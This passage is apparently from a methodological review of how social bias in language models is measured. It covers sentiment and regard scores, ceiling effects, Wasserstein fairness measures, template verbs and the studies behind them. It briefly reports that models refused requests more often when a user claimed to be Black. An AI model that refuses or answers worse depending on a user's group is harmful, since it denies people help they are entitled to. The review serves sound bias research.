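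The exception is "A blind Hindu woman", for which addition predicts 0.22 and the models averaged 0.16. In Magee and colleagues' own stricter test, this prompt and "A deaf Hindu woman" were the only two that scored below every single category and every pair of categories they contain. Testing religion, gender and disability one at a time would have missed them. For most other combinations, the single categories were a good guide to the combined score.

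### Why a low R² does not rule out a real gap

Magee and colleagues also fitted a regression to the sentence scores and report an *R*² of 0.07. Like eta squared, *R*² is a proportion of the total variation, so the regression explains 7% of the variation and leaves 93% unexplained. The regression included whether the prompt named a gender, a disability or a religion, but not which one, so it treated "Muslim" and "Buddhist" as identical. The 7% is therefore not the share explained by the group a prompt names. The other variables were the lengths of the prompt and the sentence, the size of the model and the amount of training data. Sentence length alone has a correlation of −0.23 with sentiment, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation, so most of the 7% probably has nothing to do with social groups.

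A regression that did distinguish the religions would still have a low *R*². The published means imply that the religion term accounts for at least 1.4% of the variation in scores, and probably not much more. Yet 37% of sentences for "Buddhist" are positive, against 21% for "Muslim", and a regular user could notice that difference over many sentences. *R*² is low despite this gap because it measures how well the group term predicts the tone of a single sentence, and single sentences vary enormously whichever group they are about. Hu and colleagues similarly report an *R*² of about 0.04 for the we/they comparison, where the gap is between 48% and 32%.

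### The shift towards positive text

By 2024 the typical output was very different. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with 41 disability labels, five gender labels and four class labels, alone and in combination. For each label or combination, the models wrote a first-person self-description and a short story about the person completing a task. On VADER's scale from −1 to 1, the average scores were 0.70 for GPT-3.5, 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.64 for Llama 3.

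The prompts probably account for some of this positive sentiment. A story about someone completing a task is likely to end happily, and the stories averaged 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the self-descriptions. VADER scores also rise with length, so a passage of several mildly pleasant sentences can score close to 1.

The overall averages were high, but scores differed widely between labels. GPT-4's texts averaged 0.70 when the prompt had only a disability label and 0.93 when it had only a gender label. In the self-descriptions, "person with intellectual disabilities" averaged 0.97 and "person with PTSD" −0.62. Depression, anorexia and borderline personality disorder also scored low in one or both tasks. Some of the difference must come from the subject matter, because an honest first-person account of PTSD will contain words that VADER counts as negative.

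The study therefore added a second measure, regard, which rates how a text makes the group it mentions look to others. Most texts were positive on this measure too. For prompts with only a disability label, 55% of GPT-4's texts showed positive regard and 15% negative. When the prompt also had a gender label, the figures were 72% and 5%. In GPT-3.5, sentiment differed significantly between the types of prompt, but regard did not.

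The researchers ranked GPT-4 best because its text was the most positive, but they warned that high scores may reflect "inspiration porn", the portrayal of disabled people as heroic for the benefit of a non-disabled audience. In the GPT-2 era, a higher score for a disadvantaged group was usually a good sign, but it is not necessarily one when nearly all the text is positive.

### When a gap is trustworthy

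With samples this large, statistical significance is again a poor guide to which gaps to believe. If Magee and colleagues' sentences were independent, the gap of 0.02 between "Muslim" and no religion would be about six standard errors, but its direction changes from one model to another. A better check is whether the gap is large compared with its own variation across models and prompts. The gap between "Muslim" and "Buddhist" passes this check, since it is at least 0.10 in all eight models, and "Muslim" stayed lowest and "Buddhist" highest in the religion list even after the fairy-tale opening that reversed the result for "man".

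The terms also need to match in everything except the group. "We" and "they" are both short, common pronouns that fit the same grammar. Written Chinese has an even closer pair, since the masculine and feminine words for "they" sound the same and differ in one part of a character. Liu and colleagues found that the base models were more likely to write negative sentences after the feminine form, with odds ratios between 1.1 and 1.3. The effect is small, but few differences other than gender could explain it, though the masculine form is also used for mixed groups. "Disabled" and "with Down syndrome" match much less well. "Disabled" is a general adjective that also describes switched-off machines, while "with Down syndrome" is a medical phrase, so a gap between their scores may have little to do with attitudes to the two groups.

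Averaging reduces the analyser's errors only when they are unrelated to the group. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* prints two bleak stories about John, a middle-class man with depression. The analyser, VADER, scored GPT-4's story −0.68 but Llama 3's, in which John's home feels like a prison, 0.83. Over hundreds of stories, errors like this largely cancel out if they are equally common for every group. If the analyser instead scores the vocabulary of one group's condition too low, a larger sample makes the average more precise but does not remove the error.

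### Does it matter if the gap mirrors real text?

A common objection is that a model with a group gap has simply learned how people write. The human sentences that Hu and colleagues collected show the same we/they pattern, and news reports about some groups do contain more violence. On this view, the model is reflecting a fact about society, and the gap should not be called a bias of the model.

The objection is right about where much of the gap comes from, but a copied pattern can still do harm. Someone who asks for a story about a blind Muslim man isn't asking for a sample of crime reporting, and a reader who keeps seeing the association is no better off if it first appeared in a newspaper. Hu and colleagues also suggest a possible feedback loop, in which people absorb a model's bias and pass it on.

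Training text also reflects society less faithfully than the objection assumes. Web text includes only some of what people write, and news favors unusual events. The four collections in the human baseline differ, with odds ratios for positive "we" sentences ranging from 1.36 to 1.97, so the size of the gap a developer treats as accurate depends on which collection they choose. A researcher who uses a model to study public discourse may want it to reproduce the gap accurately. But the developer of a chatbot that writes stories, references or advice about individual people has to justify the gap on grounds other than its accuracy as a summary of the web.

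## What the average cannot show

A model can treat two groups differently even when its texts about them have the same average sentiment. Sentiment scores measure tone, and a text can demean or stereotype a group in a neutral or cheerful tone. Very different sets of scores can also have the same mean. Comparing whole distributions of scores shows differences that the mean hides, but the scores still measure only tone.

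### Tone and regard

Two popular sentiment analysers, one of them VADER, rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, though most readers would think less of XYZ after reading it. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, used this example to argue for measuring regard (how a text makes the group it mentions look to others) instead of overall tone. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

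Under the guidelines for regard, a person's regard changes only when a text gives new information about their character. Being murdered by a neighbour doesn't lower regard, because it was done to the person. Being fired usually does, because it suggests the person did something wrong, while being laid off does not. Regard can therefore distinguish a group the model insults from a group it merely places in sad stories.

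Sheng and colleagues compared the two measures using five templates for each of two kinds of prompt. "Respect" prompts, such as "XYZ was known for", are about what people think of someone. "Occupation" prompts, such as "XYZ worked as", are about someone's job. They replaced XYZ with "The woman", "The man", "The Black person", "The White person", "The gay person" or "The straight person", and had language models, including the small version of GPT-2, continue the sentence. They then changed the group term back to XYZ in 360 of the texts, and three people rated each text for both sentiment and regard.

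The raters agreed moderately well. Across all six rating options, which included "mixed" and "does not make sense", Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 for sentiment and 0.49 for regard. Kappa measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. For positive, neutral and negative ratings alone, it was 0.60 for sentiment and 0.67 for regard. People agreed on regard at least as well as on sentiment, even though regard may sound more subjective.

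For the 302 texts that most raters called positive, neutral or negative, Sheng and colleagues calculated these rank correlations:

| Compared ratings | Respect prompts | Occupation prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

For respect prompts, human ratings of sentiment and regard are almost interchangeable, because these texts tend to contain adjectives that both set the tone and describe the person. Texts about occupations use more neutral wording and leave the reader to judge the job, which weakens the link between sentiment and regard. VADER's own errors weaken it further, so its scores for occupation texts correlate with regard at only 0.54.

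Even these correlations are probably higher than they would be in ordinary output. For each prompt, Sheng and colleagues picked three texts that VADER had scored as positive and three that it had scored as negative. This excluded texts that VADER rated as neutral, such as the pimp sentence, and sentiment and regard are most likely to differ in neutral sentences about jobs.

The choice of prompt also reversed the gender gap. GPT-2 wrote more negatively about men after respect prompts and more negatively about women after occupation prompts, where the word "prostitute" appeared often. A single average over all ten templates could have hidden both gaps. The texts were more negative about Black people than White people, and about gay people than straight people, in both contexts. For the respect prompts, the gaps in negative texts were larger when measured by regard than by VADER, so Sheng and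 colleagues warn that sentiment scores may understate bias.

Regard also has weaknesses. The guidelines treat working as a doctor as positive, as a waitress as neutral and as an escort as negative, so the measure builds in a ranking of jobs by prestige. Automatic scoring is also less reliable than human rating. Sheng and colleagues trained their regard classifier on 212 sentences, and it was right about 79% of the time on 30 others. With so few test sentences, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* still uses a regard classifier from this work, but only for gender and race, because of the limits of the classifier's training data. Panda and colleagues use regard scores for disability, which Sheng and colleagues did not study.

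### Positive and neutral stereotypes

Regard, like sentiment, runs from negative to positive, so it also misses flattering stereotypes. "Asians are good at math" is favourable in both tone and regard, but it can still harm an Asian student who struggles with maths if a teacher assumes they don't need help. A model that repeats the stereotype in every story about an Asian character would raise that group's average sentiment score.

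*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) measured how common such stereotypes are. The researchers asked US crowdworkers to write a stereotype and an anti-stereotype for each of 321 terms for genders, professions, races and religions. In one item, the blank in "Girls tend to be more ... than boys" can be "soft" (the stereotype) or "determined" (the anti-stereotype). Five other workers checked each item, and the researchers kept those on which at least three agreed.

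A sentiment classifier labelled 59% of the stereotypes and 67% of the anti-stereotypes as positive. The 59% overstates the share of flattering stereotypes, because the classifier had no neutral class and counted sentences such as "My housekeeper is a Mexican" as positive. The figure does show that most of the stereotypes in the collection were not negative in tone.

Nadeem and colleagues also tested whether sentiment can identify stereotypes, using a rule that always picks the more negative of two options. The rule picked the stereotype 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but its accuracy varied greatly by subject. For race, it was about 70%. For gender and professions, it was 47% and 43% on fill-in-the-blank items, and 58% and 61% on items whose options were whole sentences. Negative tone is therefore a fairly useful sign of a racial stereotype in this collection, but it is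 little better than guessing for gender and professions when both kinds of item are counted.

Many stereotypes have almost no emotional tone. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), which describes a method for finding stereotypes in training data, gives "spent the whole day at the hairdresser's" as a neutral example. Models can also stereotype a group through the role they give it. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) had models write debates and measured how often they put each of five groups (Western, Arab, Indian, South Asian and African) in stereotyped roles. In English debates about economic backwardness, GPT-4o gave the stereotyped role to Africans 58.4% of the time, compared with 20% for an even split. The models avoided slurs, so a check for abusive wording would have found little.

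Favourable and unfavourable stereotypes about the same group can also cancel out in an average. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models and found that Hispanic-associated names led them to infer both more poverty and higher cognitive ability. A single score averaging the two would be close to neutral.

### Disabled people in generated posts and on Reddit

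Bombieri and colleagues compared what models write when posing as disabled people with what disabled people write about themselves. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to imagine being a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or an unspecified disability, and to write a social media post. The post had to introduce the person and do one of six things, such as share the day's emotions or ask the community a question. Each model wrote 360 posts, ten for each combination of disability and task.

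The researchers collected 1,250 human-written posts from Reddit, using r/disability and one discussion forum for each of the five conditions. They kept only first-person posts by people who said they were disabled.

VADER rated 99.72% of GPT-4o mini's posts as positive, or all but one of the 360. Gemini had the lowest share of the three models, at 96.39%. On Reddit, 53.06% of the posts were negative. A separate classifier found moderate signs of depression in about 26% of the Reddit posts and severe signs in another 20%. It found none in GPT-4o mini's posts, even though one sixth of them were supposed to come from a person with depression.

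Bombieri and colleagues then looked for words that were significantly more common in one set of posts than in the other, keeping only words that a standard word list links to an emotion. Words more common in the models' posts included "share", "community", "unique", "inclusion", "journey", "grateful" and "proud". Those more common in the Reddit posts included "job", "pain", "school", "doctor", "worse", "hate" and "money". The models' posts also tended to follow the same story, in which a challenge leads to personal growth and then to acceptance, while many of the Reddit posts describe exhaustion or frustration without any resolution. These differences are more informative than the percentages because they show that the generated posts leave out money worries, medical treatment and trouble at work.

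The comparison with Reddit cannot show that the models idealise disability in particular, because they might write cheerful posts no matter who they are writing as. Bombieri and colleagues therefore had each model write another 360 posts as simply "a person". These were almost all positive too, so comparing the shares of positive posts would have shown almost no difference between the groups.

The content still differed. Posts by the "disabled" personas stood out for words about inclusion and overcoming hardship ("inclusive", "struggle", "strength", "victory" and "determined"), while posts by the generic personas stood out for words about work and social life ("career", "productivity", "adventure", "festival" and "dinner"). In all three models, the disability posts also had a smaller share of words linked to joy and a larger share linked to sadness.

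Part of the difference in emotion words comes from the prompts. The words that set the disability posts apart include "disability", "blindness" and "depression". These repeat what the model was told to write about, and all three are in the emotion word list. Of the emotional associations of the words that set the disability posts apart, 39% were negative, compared with 21% for the generic posts. That gap would probably shrink without the names of the conditions. The lack of careers and dinners in the disability posts is harder to explain this way, because a prompt that mentions deafness doesn't prevent the model from writing about going out to dinner.

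The contrast with Reddit also has limits. People often turn to a support forum when something is wrong, so the posts probably overstate how unhappy disabled people are in general. The models had to introduce themselves, which encourages a friendly tone, while the Reddit users wrote for their own reasons. The study has no Reddit posts by non-disabled people, who may also be far gloomier online than a chatbot writing as a "person". Depression forums supplied 16% of the Reddit posts, about the same as the depression persona's share of the generated posts, so they are not overrepresented. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and no disabled people took part in judging the generated posts.

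### The ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when so many results are close to the top of a scale that the scale can no longer separate them. Gemini's disability posts were 96.39% positive, so even if all its generic posts had been positive, the gap would have been only 3.61 percentage points. For GPT-4o mini, the largest possible gap was 0.3 points. Both gaps had to be small, whether or not the two sets of posts portrayed people equally well.

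Using the raw VADER scores instead of percentages helps less than one might expect, because VADER's formula compresses high totals of word values. The generated posts are around 200 words long, so a cheerful one can easily reach a high total. A post with a total of 20 scores 0.982, while one with 50% more positive wording, for a total of 30, scores only 0.992. In a short text, by contrast, raising the total from 1 to 2 raises the score from 0.25 to 0.46.

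With GPT-2 or BERT, scores covered much of the scale, and if two groups had similar averages, the model had at least produced a similar mix of pleasant and unpleasant text about them. When a chatbot writes pleasantly about everyone, similar averages may show only that its developers trained it to be pleasant.

Bias can also persist when the prompt doesn't name the group. Hofmann and colleagues, as summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect of a text suggested that the writer was African American. More recently, all 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* rated writers as less professional and less employable based on dialect. A template that names the group would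 miss this bias, because the name triggers the careful wording that developers have trained into the model.

A researcher can reduce the ceiling effect with prompts that allow a wider range of answers, such as a request for a complaint or a story about a bad day. A wider spread of scores makes tone easier to compare, but it would not have shown that the generic person had a career and the disabled person did not.

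### Equal means, different scores

Suppose a sentiment analyser gives scores from 0 to 1. Every completion about group A scores 0.5, while half of the completions about group B score 0 and the other half score 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so the group gap is zero, even though the completions about group A are all neutral and those about group B are either very negative or very positive.

Similarly, among the occupation sentences that people rated for Sheng and colleagues, those about Black people were more often positive in regard, and also more often negative, than those about White people. An average would have hidden this difference, though with only about 25 sentences per group, it may be due to chance.

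Using zero as a target, as *MASCRDM* does, has the same problem. A model whose outputs score 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half has the same mean as a model whose outputs all score zero.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the full distributions of scores with the Wasserstein-1 distance. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand spread along the scale, this is the smallest average distance the sand has to move to turn one pile into the other. In the example, half of group A's scores must move from 0.5 to 0 and the other half from 0.5 to 1. Every score moves by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5.

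For scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

$$W_1(P_a, P_b) = \int_0^1 \left| \, p(S_a > \tau) - p(S_b > \tau) \, \right| d\tau .$$

Here $P_a$ is the distribution of scores for group *a*, $S_a$ is the score of a random completion about that group, and $\tau$ is a threshold above which a text counts as positive. The formula averages the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of positive texts over all thresholds. In the example, at any threshold below 0.5, all of group A's texts count as positive but only half of group B's do, a difference of 0.5. At any threshold from 0.5 up to 1, none of group A's texts count as positive but half of group B's still do, so the difference is again 0.5, and so is the average.

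Leaving out the absolute value gives the ordinary gap between the means:

$$\bar{S}_a - \bar{S}_b = \int_0^1 \left[ \, p(S_a > \tau) - p(S_b > \tau) \, \right] d\tau .$$

In the example, the difference is +0.5 at the lower thresholds and −0.5 at the higher ones, so they cancel out. The Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore never smaller than the size of the group gap. The distance and the size of the gap are equal when one group has at least as many positive texts as the other at every threshold.

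The distance also doesn't require choosing a cut-off. Studies that count a VADER score of 0.5 or more as positive may get a different result with a cut-off of 0.3, whereas the distance takes every cut-off into account. Huang and colleagues report a distance of 0.13 between the scores Google's analyser gave GPT-2's texts about bakers and those it gave the texts about accountants.

### Individual and group fairness

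Huang and colleagues built two measures of bias from this distance, and for both of them a lower value is better. The individual fairness measure compares prompts that are identical except for the group term. With *M* templates and a set *A* of group terms, it is

$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{2}{M\,|A|\,(|A|-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{\{a,b\} \subset A} W_1\!\left(P_a^m, P_b^m\right),$$

where $P_a^m$ is the distribution of scores for template *m* filled in with term *a*. It is simply the average distance over all pairs of terms and all templates. The 29 occupations form 406 pairs, so ten templates give 4,060 distances. The name comes from a principle in fairness research that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. The "individuals" here are prompts.

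The group fairness measure first pools each group's scores from all templates into one distribution, $P_a$. It then compares each group with the distribution of all the scores together, $P_*$:

$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} W_1(P_a, P_*) .$$

Pooling the templates can hide a bias that depends on the prompt. Suppose texts about men always score 0.2 with one template and 0.8 with another, while texts about women score 0.8 and 0.2. After pooling, both groups have half their scores at 0.2 and half at 0.8, so the group measure is zero. The individual measure compares men and women within each template and gives 0.6. The reversed gender gap that Sheng and colleagues found in GPT-2 is a milder version of this pattern.

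The two measures also have different scales. With two groups of equal size, each group makes up half of the pooled distribution, so its distance from the pool is half its distance from the other group. In the example with groups A and B, a single template would give an individual measure of 0.5 and a group measure of 0.25. The smaller group measure is not evidence that the model is fairer to groups than to individuals.

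### What the distance leaves out

The Wasserstein-1 distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which group's texts are more negative. A researcher still needs the means for that or, better, a plot of both distributions.

Small samples also inflate the distance. Two samples from the same distribution will differ a little by chance, and the distance counts every difference as positive. This chance distance averages at most about 0.02 with 1,000 completions per prompt, as in most of the tests by Huang and colleagues, but it can reach about 0.08 with 50. In one check, people rather than programs rated 50 sentences per prompt. After training meant to reduce bias, the distance between "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the distance between "Libya" and "Iceland" fell from 0.291 to 0.155. The 0.056 could be entirely due to chance, while the 0.155 probably reflects a real difference.

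Both fairness measures are averages, so they can hide a severe bias against one group. Ten countries, for example, form 45 pairs. If 44 pairs had a distance of 0.05 and one had a distance of 0.5, the average would be 0.06. The scores also depend on which terms are compared. Huang and colleagues chose their ten countries, which include Syria, Libya, Denmark and Iceland, from a longer list because the model wrote especially positively or negatively about them. A random set of countries would probably have given lower scores.

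Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, reports an average that hides a difference. Six models repeatedly chose between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped completion of Reddit posts. Sun scored how one-sided the choices were, from 0 for an even split to 1 for the same choice every time. For gender stereotypes in English, the average was 0.247, almost exactly the 0.246 that coin tosses would produce with ten answers per post. But the average was 0.200 for positive stereotypes and 0.293 for negative ones, and the overall figure looked like chance only because it combined the two. The score doesn't measure which option the models preferred, so the difference is not evidence that they endorse negative stereotypes.

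A model can also get a perfect fairness score by ignoring the group term. Huang and colleagues saw this when they trained models to have similar internal states for different occupations. In a model trained on news, a strong version of this training cut the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation from 9.9% to 1.8%. With a still stronger version, a model wrote nearly the same irrelevant text for "sheriff" and "designer". A second method, which adjusted only the information related to sentiment, kept the text more relevant at a similar level of fairness. For this reason, Huang and colleagues report relevance alongside fairness, and others who use their measures should too.

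Finally, the distance compares only sentiment scores, so it can't detect differences that those scores don't capture. If the posts about disabled and generic people had identical distributions of VADER scores, their distance would be zero, even though the posts would still portray disabled people without careers.

### Neutral tone and worse answers

A chatbot can give advice that is pleasant but useless. Panda and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about visual and hearing impairments. The answers were fluent, but some suggested wheelchair access for blind people, or Braille and text-to-speech software for deaf people. Many left out the obvious tools, such as screen readers for blind people and live captions for deaf people. A sentiment analyser cannot detect these errors, because "Braille" and "captions" are equally neutral words.

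To measure answer quality on a larger scale, Panda and colleagues had another language model rate each answer's relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Depending on the model, 23% to 57% of the answers to questions that mentioned a disability scored at least 5% lower than the answers to the matching neutral questions. Across the 21 models, the share of answers that dropped in quality has a correlation of only 0.34 with the share that dropped in VADER score, as calculated here from the published results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-highest share of drops in VADER score but the third-lowest share of drops in quality. GPT-4o had fewer drops in VADER score than most models but more drops in quality.

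These shares are easy to over-interpret because they count falls but not rises. If two answers' scores differed only by chance, nearly half of the pairs would still show a fall. The VADER shares, which range from 50% to 62%, are therefore weaker evidence of a difference in tone than they seem. The quality ratings depend on a model's judgement, although Panda and colleagues compared them with human ratings. The specific errors are stronger evidence because a reader can check, for example, that a deaf person has no use for text-to-speech software.

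An average sentiment score cannot show whether a model answers multiple-choice questions less accurately for some users than for others, because the sentiment of the chosen option does not determine whether it is correct. Haq and Saldías describe an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions along with a short biography of the user. The models were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or an origin outside the United States.

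Average sentiment can also hide differences in refusals. In their experiment with two open models, Haq and Saldías found more refusals when the user claimed to be Black. A polite refusal can score close to neutral, so it may barely change the group's average, and it has no effect if the researcher discards refusals before scoring. Sun's test, for example, records refusals separately and calculates its bias score only from valid answers. Suppose a model refuses 30% of one group's requests and 5% of another's, and answers the rest in the same tone. The sentiment gap between the two groups' answers is zero, even though the model refuses the first group six times as often.

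## How the choice of verb changes the result

An average over prompts can also hide differences between the prompts. Hassan and colleagues' *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination* reports one mean for each set of sentences, combining results from 14 connecting verbs. A group can score worse than the control with one verb and better with another. Although the verb is the same for every group, it limits which words can come next, and so how far apart the groups' scores can be.

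### What can follow a verb

"The person feels ..." calls for an emotion or a sensation, and most words for these are clearly positive or negative, such as "happy", "guilty" or "safe". "The person supervises ..." calls for people or things to be in charge of, such as "children" or "construction", and a sentiment analyser will score most of these near zero. If a model tends to produce more negative words for one group, that tendency has more chances to affect the scores after "feels" than after "supervises".

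Some verbs have several uses. "Develops" can be followed by "software" or "symptoms". "Has" can be a main verb ("has children") or an auxiliary ("has died"). A disability term in the prompt may change which use is more likely, and then the gap in sentiment scores reflects a change of topic as much as a change of tone.

The verb also affects the scoring. Hassan and colleagues put each word into the sentence "The person [connecting verb] [word]", so the analyser scores the verb along with the word. The same word can therefore score differently after different verbs. For example, "The person manages pain" describes a better situation than "The person feels pain". This does not bias the comparison between groups for a given verb, because identical predictions would still give identical scores.

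The 14 verbs are "does", "has", "innovates", "produces", "develops", "teaches", "instructs", "manages", "leads", "supervises", "guides", "advises", "feels" and "perceives". Hassan and colleagues mixed common verbs with more specific ones so that the analysis would depend less on any single verb. It does, but seven of the verbs, "teaches" to "advises", describe instructing or directing other people, and they make up half of the average. Only two concern what a person feels or notices. Another researcher could defend a list with "wants", "fears" and "earns" just as easily, and might get a different mean.

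### Results for four verbs

Hassan and colleagues show separate results for the verbs "develops", "feels", "supervises" and "has". They compare the control set, which names no group, with sets that have a disability term, either alone or with a race or gender term.

| Verb | Control set | Sets with a disability term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| develops | positive | negative |
| feels | near neutral | negative, slightly more so with a race term than with a gender term |
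| supervises | near neutral | negative, most of all with the disability term alone |
| has | negative | negative, most of all with an added gender term |

The three disability sets have negative scores for all four verbs. This supports the study's main finding, because the negative scores don't depend on any one of these verbs.

The order of the three sets changes with the verb, which matters for the study's question about intersectionality. With "supervises", sentences were less negative when they had a second label, but with "has", they were most negative when the second label was a gender term. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the sets' nearly equal overall means don't show that a second label has no effect.

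The controls are not all neutral either. The control for "develops" is positive, so even if disabled people had the same score after "develops" and "has", the gap from the control would be larger for "develops". A fair comparison therefore subtracts each verb's own control. But that control is a single sentence with at most ten predicted words, compared with 12 sentences per verb for disability alone, 72 with a race term and 204 with a gender term. A few different words after "The person develops" could change the sign of the control score.

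The result for "supervises" is surprising because few negative words seem likely to follow that verb. Hassan and colleagues suggest that the words a model predicts after an action verb may depend on stereotypes it has learned about the subject. If BERT's training text rarely described disabled people as supervisors, the model might predict something other than the usual "employees". Confirming this explanation would require reading the words BERT predicted after "supervises" in each set, which the averages don't show.

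### Why similar verb means do not justify averaging

Hassan and colleagues cite a one-way ANOVA as their reason for averaging over the verbs. That test checks whether some verbs have higher mean scores than others, but not whether the gap between groups is similar for every verb, which is what averaging the gaps safely requires. When the gap depends on the verb, statisticians call this an interaction between group and verb.

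The difference is easiest to see if we split the mean score for group *g* and verb *v* into four parts:

$$\bar{S}_{g,v} = \mu + \alpha_g + \beta_v + \gamma_{g,v} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_g$ is the effect of the group, $\beta_v$ is the effect of the verb, and $\gamma_{g,v}$ is whatever is particular to that group with that verb. The gap between groups *a* and *b* for one verb is then

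$$\Delta_v = (\alpha_a - \alpha_b) + (\gamma_{a,v} - \gamma_{b,v}) .$$

The verb effect $\beta_v$ cancels out of the gap between the groups because both groups share it. The one-way ANOVA, however, tests $\beta_v$. It could therefore find large differences between verbs when the gap is the same for all of them, or find no differences when the gap varies widely from verb to verb.

As an extreme case of the second kind, suppose disabled people score −0.20 and unlabelled people 0.20 with one verb, and the scores are reversed with another. If the groups have equal numbers of sentences, both verbs have a mean of zero, so the ANOVA shows no difference between them. The gap between the groups is −0.40 with the first verb and +0.40 with the second, so the average gap of zero is wrong for both.

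If the ANOVA included all the sentences, its verb means would also mostly describe the large set with three labels and reveal little about the disability terms alone. A two-way ANOVA with an interaction term would be a better test, but it would need more than one control sentence per verb to separate a real interaction from chance.

A less extreme example shows how much a short list of verbs can affect the result. Suppose three verbs give gaps of +0.10, −0.05 and −0.14. The mean is

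$$\frac{0.10 - 0.05 - 0.14}{3} = -0.03 ,$$

so the model appears slightly more negative about the first group. Without the third verb, the mean is (0.10 − 0.05) / 2 = +0.025, and the model appears slightly more positive about that group. Without the first verb, it is −0.095. All three figures come from the same model, the same groups and the same analyser.

The three gaps have a standard deviation of 0.12, so their mean has a standard error of 0.07. With so few verbs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.27. Scoring more completions for the same three verbs would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between the verbs. With 14 verbs and the same spread, the margin of error would be about 0.07, nearly as large as the gap of −0.075 that the BERT study found between disability terms alone and the control. The spread in this example is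 invented, and the spread for BERT may be smaller, but the published averages don't include it.

### Openings and loaded verbs in sentiment tests

Other researchers have changed the wording around a group term and measured the sentiment of the generated text. Magee and colleagues added "Once upon a time," to their prompts for the smallest GPT-2 model, and the overall mean rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

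| Term in the prompt | Mean without the opening | Mean with "Once upon a time" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| man | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| woman | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| transgender person | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Muslim | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Buddhist | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The fairy-tale opening moved "man" from last to first among the three gender terms in the table, but it also shrank the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 0.15 to 0.04, so the model's fairy tales were about equally positive for all three. "Muslim" stayed lowest among the religion terms, 0.17 below "Buddhist" both times. Compared with prompts that had no religious label, "Muslim" scored 0.02 higher without the opening and at least 0.07 lower with it.

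The ranking of the disability terms also changed. "Who uses a wheelchair" had the second-highest score of the ten without the opening and tied for the lowest with it. Its mean rose from 0.31 to 0.34, but the others rose more.

Magee and colleagues also tried the openings "In today's news," "Thankfully," and "I am" in smaller tests. These gave the same pattern as no opening, so the fairy-tale result is not just an effect of longer prompts. They call a bias "weak" if it depends on context and "strong" if it doesn't. The distinction is useful, but a few openings in one small model are not enough to show that a bias is independent of context. The evidence for a strong bias against "Muslim" also includes the term's low scores in the other seven models.

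Loaded verbs can affect sentiment in ways that the mean largely misses. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, used 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia in which an editor had replaced slanted wording with something more neutral, such as "claimed" with "said". The changed wording was at most five words long and was not always a verb. They gave both versions to four GPT-2 models and GPT-3 and compared the continuations. The slanted prompts led to both more positive text and more negative text.

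For GPT-3, a sentiment classifier labelled the continuations as follows. (The text of the study has the two neutral shares the other way round, but only this arrangement makes each row add up to 100%.)

| Prompt | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slanted wording | 23% | 31% | 46% |
| Neutral wording | 16% | 54% | 30% |

The means are −0.23 and −0.14 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The difference of 0.09 looks modest, but the share of neutral text fell by 23 percentage points. In the smallest GPT-2 model's text, positive words rose from 4.0% to 5.0% and negative words from 3.8% to 4.9%, so the two increases would almost cancel out in a simple mean.

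Patel and Pavlick did not compare social groups, so their results provide no direct evidence about gaps between groups. But the results do suggest a risk for anyone writing templates. With "claims" instead of "says", a model may write more emotional text about every group. The text could then differ more between groups, and some of those differences will not appear in the mean.

### Tests that measure gendered words

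The largest effects of small wording changes come from tests that don't measure sentiment. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) tested how strongly GPT-2 links occupations to men. They inserted occupations into 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that", and measured the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.

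The average difference is 0.064 for the six templates ending in "that" and 0.167 for the eleven ending in "because". Most of the verbs differ between the two lists, so this gap is not purely an effect of the last word. Only "yelled" appears in both, with a difference of 0.100 before "that" and 0.136 before "because". Changing only the verb, from "wanted that" to "desired that", raises the difference from 0.006 to 0.040. Alnegheimish and colleagues attribute this to "desired" being a more powerful and masculine word.

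Part of this has a simpler explanation. A pronoun is a natural next word after "because" but an unlikely one after the awkward phrase "The baker wanted that", and when both pronouns are rare, the difference between their probabilities has to be small. The ratio of the two probabilities avoids this problem and varies much less. "He" is on average 2.3 times as likely as "she" in the "that" templates and 2.5 times as likely in the "because" templates. For "yelled", the ratio is slightly lower with "because". The template therefore affects how large the difference can be, just as emotional words are less likely to follow "supervises" than "feels".

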